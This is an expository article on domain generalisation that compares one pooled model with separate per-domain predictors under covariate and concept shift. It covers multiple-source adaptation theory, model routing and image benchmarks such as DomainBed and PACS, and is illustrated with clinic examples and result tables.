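# Separate models for each training domain or one shared model: which predicts better in unseen domains

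## What the choice is, and the two kinds of shift

In domain generalisation, a machine learning system has labelled examples from several sources, such as hospitals, countries or annotators, and must predict labels in another source from which it has none. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) describes an early case from blood analysis. Before a diagnosis, a pathologist has to separate one type of cell from the rest by drawing boundaries by hand on plots of the cells' measured properties. The measurements vary from patient to patient, but some trends hold for everybody, so a program might learn from past patients how to sort a new patient's cells.

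For a simpler example, suppose twenty clinics have measured a blood marker in their patients and later recorded who had a certain disease. A twenty-first clinic opens in a rural district. It has no diagnoses yet, and its doctors want a tool that predicts the disease from the marker. A tool built elsewhere may predict poorly there. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, list some reasons: hospitals collect specimens with different methods and batches of chemicals, and their populations differ in diet, environment and genes.

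Each clinic is a *domain*, a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs (here the marker) and labels (here the disease). The twenty clinics with diagnoses are the *source domains*, and the new clinic is the *target domain*. The learner can fit one model to all the patients, or fit one model per clinic and combine the twenty models to make predictions for the new clinic.

Which of these predicts better depends partly on the standard, and the literature uses two. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, want a low average error on a new domain drawn at random from the same population as the source domains. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, want a low error in the worst domain that could turn up. A method that suits the typical clinic can have a low average error and still predict badly in an unusual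 one.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A joint distribution splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). P(x) describes which inputs occur, and P(y | x), the labelling rule, describes how likely each label is for a given input. Under *covariate shift*, P(x) changes between domains and P(y | x) stays the same. Under *concept shift*, which some papers call posterior drift, P(y | x) changes. Invented figures for one source clinic and two possible new clinics show the difference.

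| Clinic | Patients with a high marker | Disease rate, high marker | Disease rate, low marker | Disease rate, all patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source clinic | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| New clinic under covariate shift | 70% | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| New clinic under concept shift | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |

In the source clinic, the best yes-or-no rule is to predict disease whenever the marker is high, which errs on 16% of patients. Under covariate shift the same rule errs on 31%, but no other rule based on the marker would do better, because the new clinic has more patients who are hard to classify. Under concept shift the rule errs on only 22%, but 8 points of that are avoidable, because predicting "no disease" for everyone would err on 14%. So we can't tell from a rise in error after a move which shift has occurred. A more useful measure is the gap between a rule's error in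 the target and the lowest error achievable there.

Real domains usually mix the two kinds of shift. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) split data sets by region, age or clinical cohort, and note that they cannot verify that the labelling rule is the same in, say, American and European heart patients. Covariate shift is the more common kind in images. For example, Robey and colleagues use microscope images of cells from several hospitals, where the colour of the stain varies but does not affect whether a cell is cancerous. In tables of records, concept shift is common because of missing variables and hidden confounders, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024).

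A missing variable can produce concept shift in the clinic example. Suppose that among patients with a high marker, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the disease at every clinic. If two thirds of these patients smoke, 60% have the disease; if one sixth smoke, 30% do. These are the two rates in the table. The difference between clinics is therefore covariate shift if the data include smoking and concept shift if they don't, so the kind of shift depends partly on which variables are recorded.

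The definitions also leave a gap when the target has inputs that no source has, because the source data do not determine P(y | x) for those inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift can then take arbitrary values. It proposes comparing the labels of each target input with those of nearby source inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which source and target points alternate along a line, very close together, and every source point has label 0 and every target point label 1. The covariate shift assumption holds because no point belongs to both domains, and the two sets of inputs are nearly indistinguishable. Yet a cut-off that is perfect on the source mislabels almost every target point. A shared labelling rule is therefore reassuring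 only if the sources cover the target's inputs well, or if labels change slowly between neighbouring inputs.

### The options

The simplest choice is a *pooled model*, a single function f(x) of the marker, fitted to the patients of all twenty clinics without information about which clinic each came from. It is usually fitted by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which picks the function with the lowest average loss on the training data. Zhu and colleagues average within each domain first and then across domains, so a clinic with 50 patients counts as much as one with 5,000. With a plain average over patients, the large clinics would dominate.

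A *domain-informed model*, f(x, m), is also one function for all clinics, but it has a second input, m, that describes the domain. It can use a different cut-off in a farming district than in a city while still learning from all the clinics' patients.

The alternative is to fit *domain-specific predictors* f₁, …, f₂₀, one per clinic, and predict in the new clinic with a weighted sum, w₁f₁(x) + … + w₂₀f₂₀(x), whose weights add up to one. *Equal averaging* gives each predictor a weight of 1/20. *Reweighting* uses unequal weights, which may depend on the target domain, the individual input, or a criterion such as worst-case error. The predictors can share components. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns one set of features from all the domains and fits only the final classifier to each domain separately.

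Reweighting in this sense puts weights on finished predictors, whereas *importance weighting* puts them on training examples before fitting. *Regularized Transport Weights* (2026) describes the standard version, which weights each source example by its input's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. For the covariate-shift clinic in the table, a source patient with a high marker would count 70/20 = 3.5 times and one with a low marker 30/80 = 0.375 times. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Shimodaira showed in 2000 that the correction matters for a parametric model only if the model cannot represent the true relation.

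### Three sources of error

The choice between one shared model and separate models is a trade-off between three errors. *Sampling noise* is the error from having few examples. *Misspecification* is the error that remains however many examples there are, because the model's class of functions cannot represent the true relation between input and label. *Mismatch* is the difference between the combined rule and the target domain's rule.

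The two kinds of shift correspond roughly to terms in a standard bound that Tian (2024) presents in *Lecture 2* for a classifier trained on one source domain. The classifier's error in the target is at most the sum of four terms: the lowest error any function in the class could reach there, a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of source examples, a term for the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules, and a term for the distance between their input distributions. The last term, for covariate shift, reflects the worst case. With enough data, covariate shift is harmless if the model can represent the true relation and the sources cover the target's inputs. When it does harm, it tends to be through noise or misspecification, because the target's patients fall where the sources have few examples or where a rough approximation fits badly.

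Separate fitting raises the noise because each predictor is fitted to only one clinic's data. Suppose every clinic has 50 patients, 10 of them with a high marker, and the true disease rate among high-marker patients is 60%. One clinic's estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Pooling the 200 high-marker patients from twenty clinics reduces it to 3.5 points. In this simple case, averaging the twenty estimates equally gives the same 3.5 points because the clinics are the same size. If the weight is split equally among only four clinics, the standard error is 7.7 points. Averaging also recovers less of the benefit of pooling when the models are more complicated. If a pattern is too faint to detect in 50 patients, none of the twenty models will capture it, and neither will their average.

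First, separate fitting can reduce misspecification. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with a single labelling rule, which can be illustrated by two clinics whose laboratories report the marker on different scales. In one clinic, readings run from 0 to 2 and patients above 1 are sick. In the other, they run from 4 to 6 and patients above 5 are sick. No reading occurs in both clinics, so one function of the reading can classify every patient correctly, but a model limited to one cut-off cannot represent that function. If 60% of patients come from the first clinic, the best single cut-off is 1, which classifies every patient in the second clinic as sick and misclassifies 20% of patients overall. A domain-informed model that uses one cut-off per clinic makes no errors.

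Two cut-offs fitted separately are also each perfect in their own clinic. But averaging their predictions with equal weights produces ties for half the patients in either clinic, and breaking those ties with a coin flip gives an error of 25%, worse than the single cut-off. So fitting separately helps here only if the weights select the right predictor. A more flexible pooled model that could represent both cut-offs would remove the problem without weights.

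The other possible gain is less mismatch. A pooled model learns the average rule across domains, which may not fit any one of them. Suppose four of the twenty clinics resemble the new one, with a disease rate of 30% among high-marker patients, and the rate in the other sixteen is 60%. Pooling gives an estimate of 54%, which is 24 points too high for the new clinic, and adding more patients in the same proportions would not correct it. Putting all the weight on the four similar clinics removes the mismatch but gives a standard error of about 7 points, which is clearly a worthwhile tradeoff. If the rate in the other sixteen were 35%, the pooled estimate would be only 4 points off, with a standard error of 3.4, and pooling would be better. The best weights therefore depend on how much the clinics differ relative to the noise in each.

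### What the learner may know about the target

All of this assumes we know which four clinics resemble the new one. Without diagnoses from the new clinic, that knowledge has to come from another source, and it comes in three levels.

The learner may have *no information* about the target until patients arrive one at a time. It can then use a pooled model or equal averaging, choose weights that guard against a bad case, or let the weights vary with each patient's marker. Or it may have *domain metadata*, facts about the domain that are available without labels, such as a clinic's location or the age of the person who annotated a text. Metadata can serve as the input m of a domain-informed model or be used to measure which sources are close to the target. Third, the learner may have *a set of unlabelled inputs*, such as the markers of the new clinic's first few hundred patients before anyone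 has diagnosed them. Zhu and colleagues treat such a set as another kind of metadata, since it describes the domain by its distribution of inputs.

Under concept shift, such information helps only if it is linked to the target's labelling rule. In the table, the new clinic under concept shift has the same share of high markers as the source clinic. Unlabelled patients from the two clinics therefore look alike, the importance weights all equal 1, and no calculation on these data can recover the new clinic's 30% instead of the source's 60%. Langseth and colleagues describe this as a problem of identification, not estimation. More source data only make the estimate of the source's rule more precise, and cross-validation does not help because its held-out portions also come from the source.

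Their argument involves a single source domain. With twenty clinics whose rules differ, one of the fitted rules may well be the one the new clinic needs, which is the main appeal of separate predictors. But identifying that rule still requires evidence about the new clinic, however many source clinics there are. Dwork and colleagues give the extreme case: if all the observed populations are identical and the unobserved one differs markedly from them, there is little reason to expect what was learned from them to apply to it.

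Every method meant to correct for concept shift assumes a link between a domain's labelling rule and some other property of the domain. Blanchard and colleagues assume a strong link, in which the labelling rule is a function of the input distribution, so two domains with the same input distribution also have the same rule. This is plausible for blood cells, which the expert labels from the plots alone, but the clinics in the table violate it. Jiang and colleagues assume that domains with a similar style, which in a photograph would include the habitat in the background, have similar rules. For the clinics, the rule could be linked to the smoking rate in each district, if smoking is what makes the rules differ.

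Dwork and colleagues instead set a weaker goal. They discard every candidate rule that does badly in any source domain, and ask only that the learner do about as well in the target as the worst remaining rule does there. This guarantee is meaningful if the sources are informative, because all the remaining rules are then good. Otherwise, some of them may fail badly in the new clinic, which would make the guarantee empty.

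A learner can test an assumed link only on the sources, by holding out some of the twenty clinics and checking its predictions against their diagnoses. Zhu and colleagues estimate the error on new domains this way. The test's reliability depends on how closely the held-out clinics resemble the one in the rural district.

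## Two sources that agree on the labels: combining finished predictors

Privacy rules can stop hospitals from pooling patient records, but each hospital may still be able to share a predictor trained on its own patients. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, asked how to combine such finished predictors. One of their motivations was speech recognition, where developers often no longer had the hundreds of gigabytes of recordings used to train each model.

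In their set-up, the learner gets, for each source, a predictor whose average loss on that source is at most ε and the distribution of the source's inputs, which in practice it estimates from unlabelled data. All sources share one labelling rule, so they differ only in their input distributions (covariate shift). The target is a *mixture* of the sources, with a share λ₁ of its inputs coming from source 1, a share λ₂ from source 2 and so on. The learner does not know these shares. In the clinic example, the target would be a new clinic whose patients are a blend of those seen at existing clinics.

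### The two-point example

Suppose there are only two inputs, a and b. Source 1 contains only a, always with label 0, and source 2 contains only b, always with label 1. The predictor trained on source 1 outputs 0 for every input and the predictor trained on source 2 outputs 1 for every input, so each is perfect on its own source. The target contains a and b in equal parts.

A fixed weighted sum that puts weight w on the second predictor outputs w for both inputs. It is off by w on a and by 1 − w on b, so its average absolute loss is 1/2 for every w. Equal averaging therefore does no better than using either predictor alone.

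Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) show similar results for other loss functions in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*. With squared loss, the best fixed weights still have a loss of 1/4. With cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, the loss grows with the number of sources. If each of p sources has its own input and its own label, any fixed weights have a loss of at least log p on some mixture, which is the same loss as guessing uniformly among the p labels.

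If the weights can depend on the input, the loss can be reduced to 0 by giving all the weight to the predictor from source 1 on a and to the predictor from source 2 on b.

A pooled model would also solve this example, because it would be trained on both labelled points, and any model that can give a and b different outputs would fit them. The example shows what can go wrong when pooling is impossible and the learner averages separate predictors instead. It doesn't support fitting separate models when pooling is possible. The predictor from source 1 was trained on a but not b, yet a fixed average gives its output the same weight on both.

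### Weighting by density

The *distribution-weighted rule* of Mansour and colleagues gives predictor k the following weight at input x:

wₖ(x) = zₖDₖ(x) / Σⱼ zⱼDⱼ(x)

Here Dₖ(x) is the density of source k at x, or the share of its examples with input x if inputs are discrete. The coefficients zₖ are non-negative, add to one and do not depend on x. If someone drew patients from the clinics in proportions z, wₖ(x) would be the probability that a patient with marker x came from clinic k.

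For example, suppose 20% of clinic A's patients and 70% of clinic B's have a high marker, and the coefficients are equal. For a high-marker patient, A's predictor gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 22% and B's gets 78%. For a low-marker patient, A's gets 0.8/1.1 = 73% and B's gets 27%. If each predictor is a table of observed disease rates and the clinics have equally many patients, these weights reproduce the pooled estimate exactly without pooling the records, because each clinic's weight is proportional to the number of such patients it has seen.

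The rule reduces to a fixed weighted average when all the sources have the same input distribution, as Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017) note in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*. The problem with fixed weights therefore comes from differences between the sources' input distributions.

If the learner knows the target's proportions λ, it can use them as the coefficients, and the loss on the target is then at most ε. The proof assumes a convex loss, so the loss of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the losses. The target's density at x is Σⱼ λⱼDⱼ(x), which is also the denominator of the weights, so the two cancel. This leaves the average of the predictors' losses on their own sources, weighted by λ, and each of those losses is at most ε.

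### One set of coefficients for every mixture

A learner that doesn't know λ could set all the coefficients equal. The weights would still vary with the input, but Mansour and colleagues proved only that the loss is at most pε for p sources, and they showed that it can come close to this bound.

A small case with ε = 10% shows how this happens. Source 1 contains only a, and its predictor is off by 0.1 there. Source 2 is 10% a and 90% b, and its predictor is perfect on b but off by 1 on a. With equal coefficients, source 2's predictor gets a weight of 0.1/1.1 = 9% on a. If both predictors err in the same direction, the combination is off by 0.18 on a. On a target that consists only of source 1, the combination then has almost twice the loss of source 1's own predictor. Moving the coefficients towards source 1 fixes this without increasing the error on b, where source 2's predictor keeps all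 the weight because no other source contains b.

The main theorem is that, for any δ > 0, there is a single set of coefficients whose rule has a loss of at most ε + δ on every mixture of the sources.

The proof starts with a procedure that raises the coefficients of the sources on which the combined rule does badly. This procedure is a continuous map from the set of possible coefficients to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one choice of z unchanged. At that z, every source's loss is at most slightly above the z-weighted average of the source losses. The coefficients therefore roughly equalise the loss across sources, although a source with a coefficient near zero can have a lower loss than the rest.

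That weighted average is also the rule's loss on a mixture with proportions z. The coefficients match those proportions, so the argument for a known target applies, and the average is at most about ε. Every source's loss is therefore at most about ε, and so is the loss on any mixture, because that loss is an average of source losses. The δ allows for a small uniform term in the densities, which keeps the weights defined and continuous where the sources have no inputs.

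Fixed weights can also equalise the losses. In the two-point example, w = 1/2 gives both sources a loss of 1/2. Only the density weighting makes the common loss small.

The right coefficients in the theorem depend on the losses, and therefore on the true labels. If the learner must choose coefficients that work under every labelling rule consistent with the predictors' accuracy, the guarantee weakens to 3ε + δ. To do better, the learner needs some labelled examples from each source, even though the premise was that it could not pool the labelled data. A small sample may be enough, and hospitals might agree to share that much.

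### Sources with different label distributions

The original theorem assumes a single function that assigns every input its label. Hoffman and colleagues extended it to labels that are random given the input, and to sources whose label distributions differ. They measure the differences with the *Rényi divergence* between two distributions P and Q:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σₓ P(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))^(α − 1)

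The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal, and a larger α makes it more sensitive to inputs that are much more common under P than under Q. It is easiest to interpret as α goes to infinity, where its exponential becomes the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x).

For predictors that output a number, the weights still depend only on the input. The bound ε grows with the divergence of the target's label distribution from each source's. In the earlier example of concept shift, 30% of high-marker patients had the disease in the new clinic and 60% in the source clinic. The target-to-source ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for having the disease and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for not having it, so with infinite α the bound becomes 1.75ε. With several sources, the bound depends on the one whose rule differs most from the target's, so it is useful when all the sources roughly agree with the target but does not improve if one source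 has exactly the right rule and the others are far off.

Hoffman and colleagues prove a result that seems stronger for classifiers that output a probability for each label. The loss is at most ε + δ on any mixture, however much the sources' labelling rules differ. Here each predictor is weighted by the joint density of input and label, so the weights can change with the label.

To see the problem with this, suppose two sources contain the same single input, always with label 0 in source 1 and always with label 1 in source 2. For each label, all the weight goes to the predictor trained on the source with that label, which gives it a probability of 1. The cross-entropy loss is zero on both sources, but the two "probabilities" add up to 2 and don't help in choosing a label. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives each label a probability of 1/2, with a loss of log 2.

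In their appendix, Hoffman and colleagues confirm that the rescaled rule can have a loss of log p when the labelling rules differ, which is no better than fixed weights. They suggest returning to weights based on the input alone, which have the weaker bound. Better density estimates cannot resolve a real conflict between labelling rules, so the learner must decide which sources' errors matter most, for example by guarding against the worst case.

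### Finding the coefficients, and how well they work

Brouwer's theorem shows that good coefficients exist but gives no practical way to find them. In their 2008 experiments, Mansour and colleagues used the target's true proportions, which a learner would not normally know.

Hoffman and colleagues supplied an algorithm that searches for the z minimising the gap between the loss on the worst source and the z-weighted average loss. This objective is not convex, but they write it as the difference of two convex functions. At each step, the algorithm replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current z, solves the resulting convex problem and moves to the solution. It may stop at a local optimum that is not global, but this is easy to check because the theorem implies that the smallest possible gap is about zero.

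They first tested the rule by predicting star ratings from the words of Amazon reviews, using 2,000 reviews each of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. On an equal mixture of all four categories, the distribution-weighted rule had a mean squared error of 1.61, against 1.74 for equal averaging and 1.91 for the best single predictor. It also beat kernel mean matching, a form of importance weighting that had an error of 1.82 despite using unlabelled reviews from the target. They did not include a pooled model in this test.

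They did include one in two image tasks. The first was to recognise digits in street photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and in two sets of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS). The second used Office, which shows 31 kinds of office object in Amazon product pictures, webcam images and digital SLR photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Test data | Equal averaging | Distribution-weighted rule | Pooled model |
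| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, mean over seven test sets | 84.0 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Digits, house numbers only | 75.7 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| Digits, all three collections | 80.7 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Office, mean over seven test sets | 81.6 | 84.7 | 83.6 |
| Office, Amazon pictures only | 69.7 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| Office, all three collections | 75.9 | 80.2 | 79.3 |

Equal averaging loses far more on digits than on office objects, probably because the digit predictors do badly outside their own collections. The network trained on MNIST reads 99.2% of MNIST digits correctly but only 15.7% of house numbers, so giving it a third of the weight on house numbers makes the combined predictions much worse. The webcam and SLR collections are much more alike, and a network trained on either is about 90% accurate on both.

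The distribution-weighted rule ties with the pooled model on digits and beats it by about one point on Office. Some of that point may come from extra capacity, because the rule uses three networks and the pooled model uses only one of the same design. The digits result is more useful because a learner without access to the full training sets could match the pooled model, using only 200 labelled images from each collection to set the coefficients.

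However, all the test sets consist of images from the source collections, alone or combined. The experiments therefore show how the rule performs when the proportions of those collections change, but provide little evidence of how it would perform on a fourth collection.

### Density estimates and domain classifiers

The rule needs the density of each source at every input, and densities are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. Hoffman and colleagues estimated them on features from inside the trained networks rather than on raw pixels. They also argued that rough estimates are good enough, because the densities only need to show which sources matter most for an input.

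Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) found in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* that rough density estimates can fail even in one dimension. In their simulation, one source had a wide cluster of inputs around −20 and a narrow one around 0. They used a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each data point and adds the bumps up. Because the bumps all had the same width, the estimate smeared out the narrow cluster. With 1,000 samples, it ranked the two sources' densities in the wrong order near 0, so the rule favoured the wrong predictor there.

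They solved this by replacing the densities with a classifier that estimates the probability that an input came from each source. By Bayes' rule, these probabilities contain all the information about the densities needed to compute the weights. The classifier also learns from all the sources' unlabelled inputs together, whereas each density estimate uses only one source's inputs.

The theoretical bounds also favour the classifier. If ε is 1% and the maximum loss is 1, the bound for kernel densities starts from the fourth root of ε, about 32%, before any factor for estimation error. The bound for the classifier starts from pε, where p is the number of sources, so it starts at 3% with three sources and 20% with twenty. Because of the factor p, the original guarantee of about ε no longer holds once the learner has to estimate the weights.

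On the Amazon reviews, the rule with kernel densities tied with equal averaging on the mixture of all four categories, with an error of 1.65, and did worse on DVDs (1.88 against 1.75). The classifier version had an error of 1.59 on the mixture, so the advantage over equal averaging on the reviews depended on how well the method distinguished the sources. On digits, the classifier version raised the mean accuracy from 94.7% to 95.4%, compared with 94.6% for the pooled model.

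### From blending to routing

Later work by the same group applies the idea to large models, where running every predictor on every input takes a lot of compute. *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) bounds the regret, or shortfall from the best available choice, on a new domain. The bound is a weighted average of the best regrets on the source domains, plus a term that shrinks as the source data grow. The follow-up, *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (2025), presents a method that sends each input to the model that suits it best and gives a guarantee for any mixture of the source domains.

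Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, combine finished language models with a small network, the gate, that sets their weights for each text. They compare the result with a single model retrained on all the data, and argue that diversity among the domains raises the retrained model's loss. For example, if two equally common domains share no texts, a single model must split its total probability between them, which adds log 2 to its log loss on average when each domain is scored separately.

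But the identity behind this argument holds for any single probability distribution over texts, including the gated combination, so the combination has the same penalty. The combination's more favourable bound measures fit to the mixture as a whole, and a retrained model that fitted the mixture perfectly would have no loss on that measure. The theory therefore does not establish an advantage for separate models.

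The experiments are better evidence. Three models with about 1.6 billion parameters each, combined by a gate, had a test loss of 4.734 per token. A retrained model of the same total size, 4.9 billion parameters, had a loss of 4.829. Matching the total size removes the difference in capacity that complicated the Office result. The gain is about 2%, and Cortes and colleagues say the combination is not guaranteed to beat retraining.

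### Targets outside the mixtures

The assumption that the target is a mixture of the sources does little harm when the input is a single yes-or-no marker. If the share of high markers is 20% in one clinic and 70% in another, mixtures of the two cover every share in between. Ten yes-or-no measurements have 1,024 possible patterns, and describing how often each occurs takes 1,023 numbers. A mixture of twenty clinics has only 19 free weights, so a new clinic will almost never be an exact mixture.

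*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) therefore extends the guarantee to any target that shares the labelling rule. When α is infinite, the loss is at most (ε + δ) times the largest ratio of the target's density to the closest mixture's density. If 90% of the new clinic's patients have a high marker, the closest mixture is the clinic where 70% do, and the largest ratio is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29. A bound of 5% then rises to 6.4%.

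These ratios multiply across independent measurements. If the same percentages apply to each of ten independent measurements, the largest ratio is 1.29 to the tenth power, about 12, and the bound rises from 5% to 62%. The best finite α only reduces it to about 52%. If the target contains an input that no source has, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The actual loss may be much lower than the bound. It comes close to the bound only if the target's extra patients are concentrated where the predictors make mistakes. But Mansour and colleagues proved that such targets exist and that the bound is nearly tight for them, so a better general guarantee would need further assumptions about where the mistakes occur.

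The two ways of computing the weights also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Where all the source densities are zero, the density-based rule has only its small uniform term left, so the weights become equal. A domain classifier must still divide a total probability of one among the known sources, and it may confidently pick one without good reason. The classifier is the better choice for new mixtures of familiar patients, but its weights could be worse than equal averaging for a clinic with new kinds of patients.

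A few labels from the target would let the learner check. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data*, study a learner that has a small labelled sample from the target and plenty of labelled source data, and treat the problem as model selection. The rural clinic would have to wait for its first confirmed diagnoses to get such labels.

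## Image benchmarks: why one pooled model is hard to beat

If nothing prevents pooling, a learner with several labelled image collections can train one network on all of them. PACS is a common benchmark for testing whether any other method works better. It has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), and each style is a domain. Researchers train on three styles, test on the fourth, and average the accuracy over the four choices of test style. A picture of a giraffe is labelled "giraffe" in every style, so the labelling rule barely changes and the shift is close to pure covariate shift.

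### DomainBed and its successor

By 2020 there were dozens of methods meant to beat plain pooling on such data, but researchers had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and compared nine methods on seven image collections under the same conditions. The collections included PACS, the much larger DomainNet (about 590,000 images in six styles), photographs from wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) and two altered versions of the MNIST digits. For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and picked the best. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

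Choosing the best setting is difficult when the target domain has no labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to do it: measuring accuracy on spare images from the source domains, holding out one source domain at a time, and measuring accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. They called the third an oracle because a real learner would not have those labels.

When settings were chosen using spare source images, ERM on the pooled data averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best of the other eight methods was CORAL, at 67.2%, which pushes the features of different domains towards the same mean and covariance. No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings. ERM also beat the best published result on PACS, by 85.7% to 84.5%, but this is weaker evidence because most earlier work used a smaller network.

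All nine methods produce a single model that receives the image but not its domain at test time. DomainBed therefore shows that more elaborate ways of training a shared model improve little on pooling, but it did not test separate predictors for each domain.

The pooled baseline has improved since then. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) kept ERM's objective but changed the training procedure. They trained for longer, put the validation images back into the training set for a final run, started from better pre-trained weights, and averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. On five of the DomainBed collections, these changes raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 64.2% to 68.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier method. Adding one of the more elaborate methods to ERM++ raised accuracy by only about another half point,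 to 69.4%.

Teterwak and colleagues also tested specialists on DomainNet. They trained one network on all the source domains, continued training a copy on each source separately, and averaged the copies' parameters into a single network. This network reached 46.1% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for plain ERM and 48.0% for averaging parameters from different points in one pooled run. The averaged specialists beat the pooled-run average only on infographics (27.2% against 24.0%). Teterwak and colleagues suggest that each domain may have too little data to train a good specialist. If so, the problem should be worse on PACS, which has about a sixtieth as many images. The test did not measure how well the specialists would do if they were kept as separate networks and their predictions were averaged.

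### What knowing the domain can add

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for why pooling works well. The classifier with the lowest possible error picks the most probable label for each input x. If it also has metadata m about the domain, it picks the most probable label given x and m. Under covariate shift, the label probabilities given x do not depend on m, so both classifiers pick the same label for every image, and knowing the domain cannot lower the best achievable error. This also holds when the probabilities vary between domains, as long as the most probable label for each image stays the same.

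They also bound the gain from metadata when the two ideal classifiers do disagree. The gain is at most the share of examples on which the classifiers disagree, and at least that share multiplied by the average margin on those examples. The margin is the difference in probability, given x and m, between the most probable label and the second most probable. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of examples with an average margin of 0.4, the gain is between 4 and 10 percentage points. Such disagreements are common when people interpret the same text differently, but should be rare for pictures of giraffes.

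Real models can still gain from metadata under covariate shift because they cannot represent every function. Zhu and colleagues consider a growing sequence of pooled function classes, each contained in a domain-informed class because domain-informed functions can ignore the metadata m. At every size, the best domain-informed function is therefore at least as good as the best pooled one. If the pooled classes can eventually approximate any function, the difference shrinks to zero as they grow.

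This result concerns the best function for the whole population of domains. It doesn't show how well a learner can find that function from three styles, or imply that the gain falls at every step.

### An example with straight lines

Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise. One source has inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other has inputs between 2 and 3, and the unseen domain has inputs between 1 and 2. The learner fits straight lines, so its models are misspecified. The best line is x − 1/6 for the first source and 5x − 37/6 for the second. Each has a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.006, on its own source.

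| Prediction rule | Error over both sources | Error in the unseen domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled line, 3x − 7/6 | 0.339 | 1.006 |
| Equal average of the two lines, 3x − 19/6 | 4.339 | 1.006 |
| Line of the nearest source | 0.006 | 0.297 |
| Pooled quadratic | 0 | 0 |

Fitting a separate line to each training domain reduces the error in those domains by a factor of about 60, but the advantage disappears in the unseen domain if the learner averages the two lines equally. The pooled line and the averaged line have the same slope, and their squared errors are equal because the pooled line is too high by 1 on average and the averaged line is too low by 1. Other fixed weights would do worse, because the two separate lines cross at x = 1.5 and only equal weights give the right slope around that point.

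Weights that depend on the input help considerably. Using the first line for inputs below 1.5 and the second for inputs above it reduces the error to 0.297. But a pooled quadratic fitted to the same data removes the error entirely without weights, so the larger function class makes the domain irrelevant here.

The quadratic succeeds partly because it has the right form. A very flexible model could also fit both sources perfectly and still take almost any shape between 1 and 2, where it has no data. Flexibility removes misspecification, but it doesn't determine the model's predictions between the sources. For images, pre-training largely determines those predictions.

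### The gain on PACS

To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of image encoders that other groups had pre-trained on large collections, leaving the encoders' weights unchanged. The pooled classifier used only these outputs, while a second classifier also used a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch", which a language model had converted into numbers. The table gives their average accuracy on PACS in percent, with the pooled classifier first.

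| Encoder family | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 95.0 → 95.4 | 96.7 → 96.8 | 98.6 → 98.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.6 → 89.0 | 93.8 → 94.1 | 96.1 → 96.3 |
| DINOv3 | 91.7 → 93.3 | 91.3 → 94.0 | 95.4 → 96.2 |

Because the classifier is linear, the description of a style can only add a constant to each class's score, the same one for every image in that style. This is like using separate cut-offs for the two laboratories in the earlier example. A better encoder makes the classes easier to separate with one set of boundaries, which leaves less to correct.

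The results fit this account only loosely. Within each family the large encoder gains less than the small one, but the medium DINOv3 encoder gains 2.7 points and the small one only 1.6. Nearly all of the medium encoder's gain comes from photographs, where the description raised the pooled classifier's accuracy from 79.6% to 90.8%. On each of the other three styles, accuracy changed by less than half a point. One odd result can dominate an average of four test styles, so I would not read much into the exact order of the gains. The more robust finding is that a pooled linear classifier on the largest CLIP encoder gets 98.6%, the same as PromptStyler, the best published method that Zhu and colleagues cite for PACS.

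### One head per style

Several groups have tried a compromise in which all sources share features but each has its own output layer, or *head*. The designs differ mainly in how they weight the heads for a new image.

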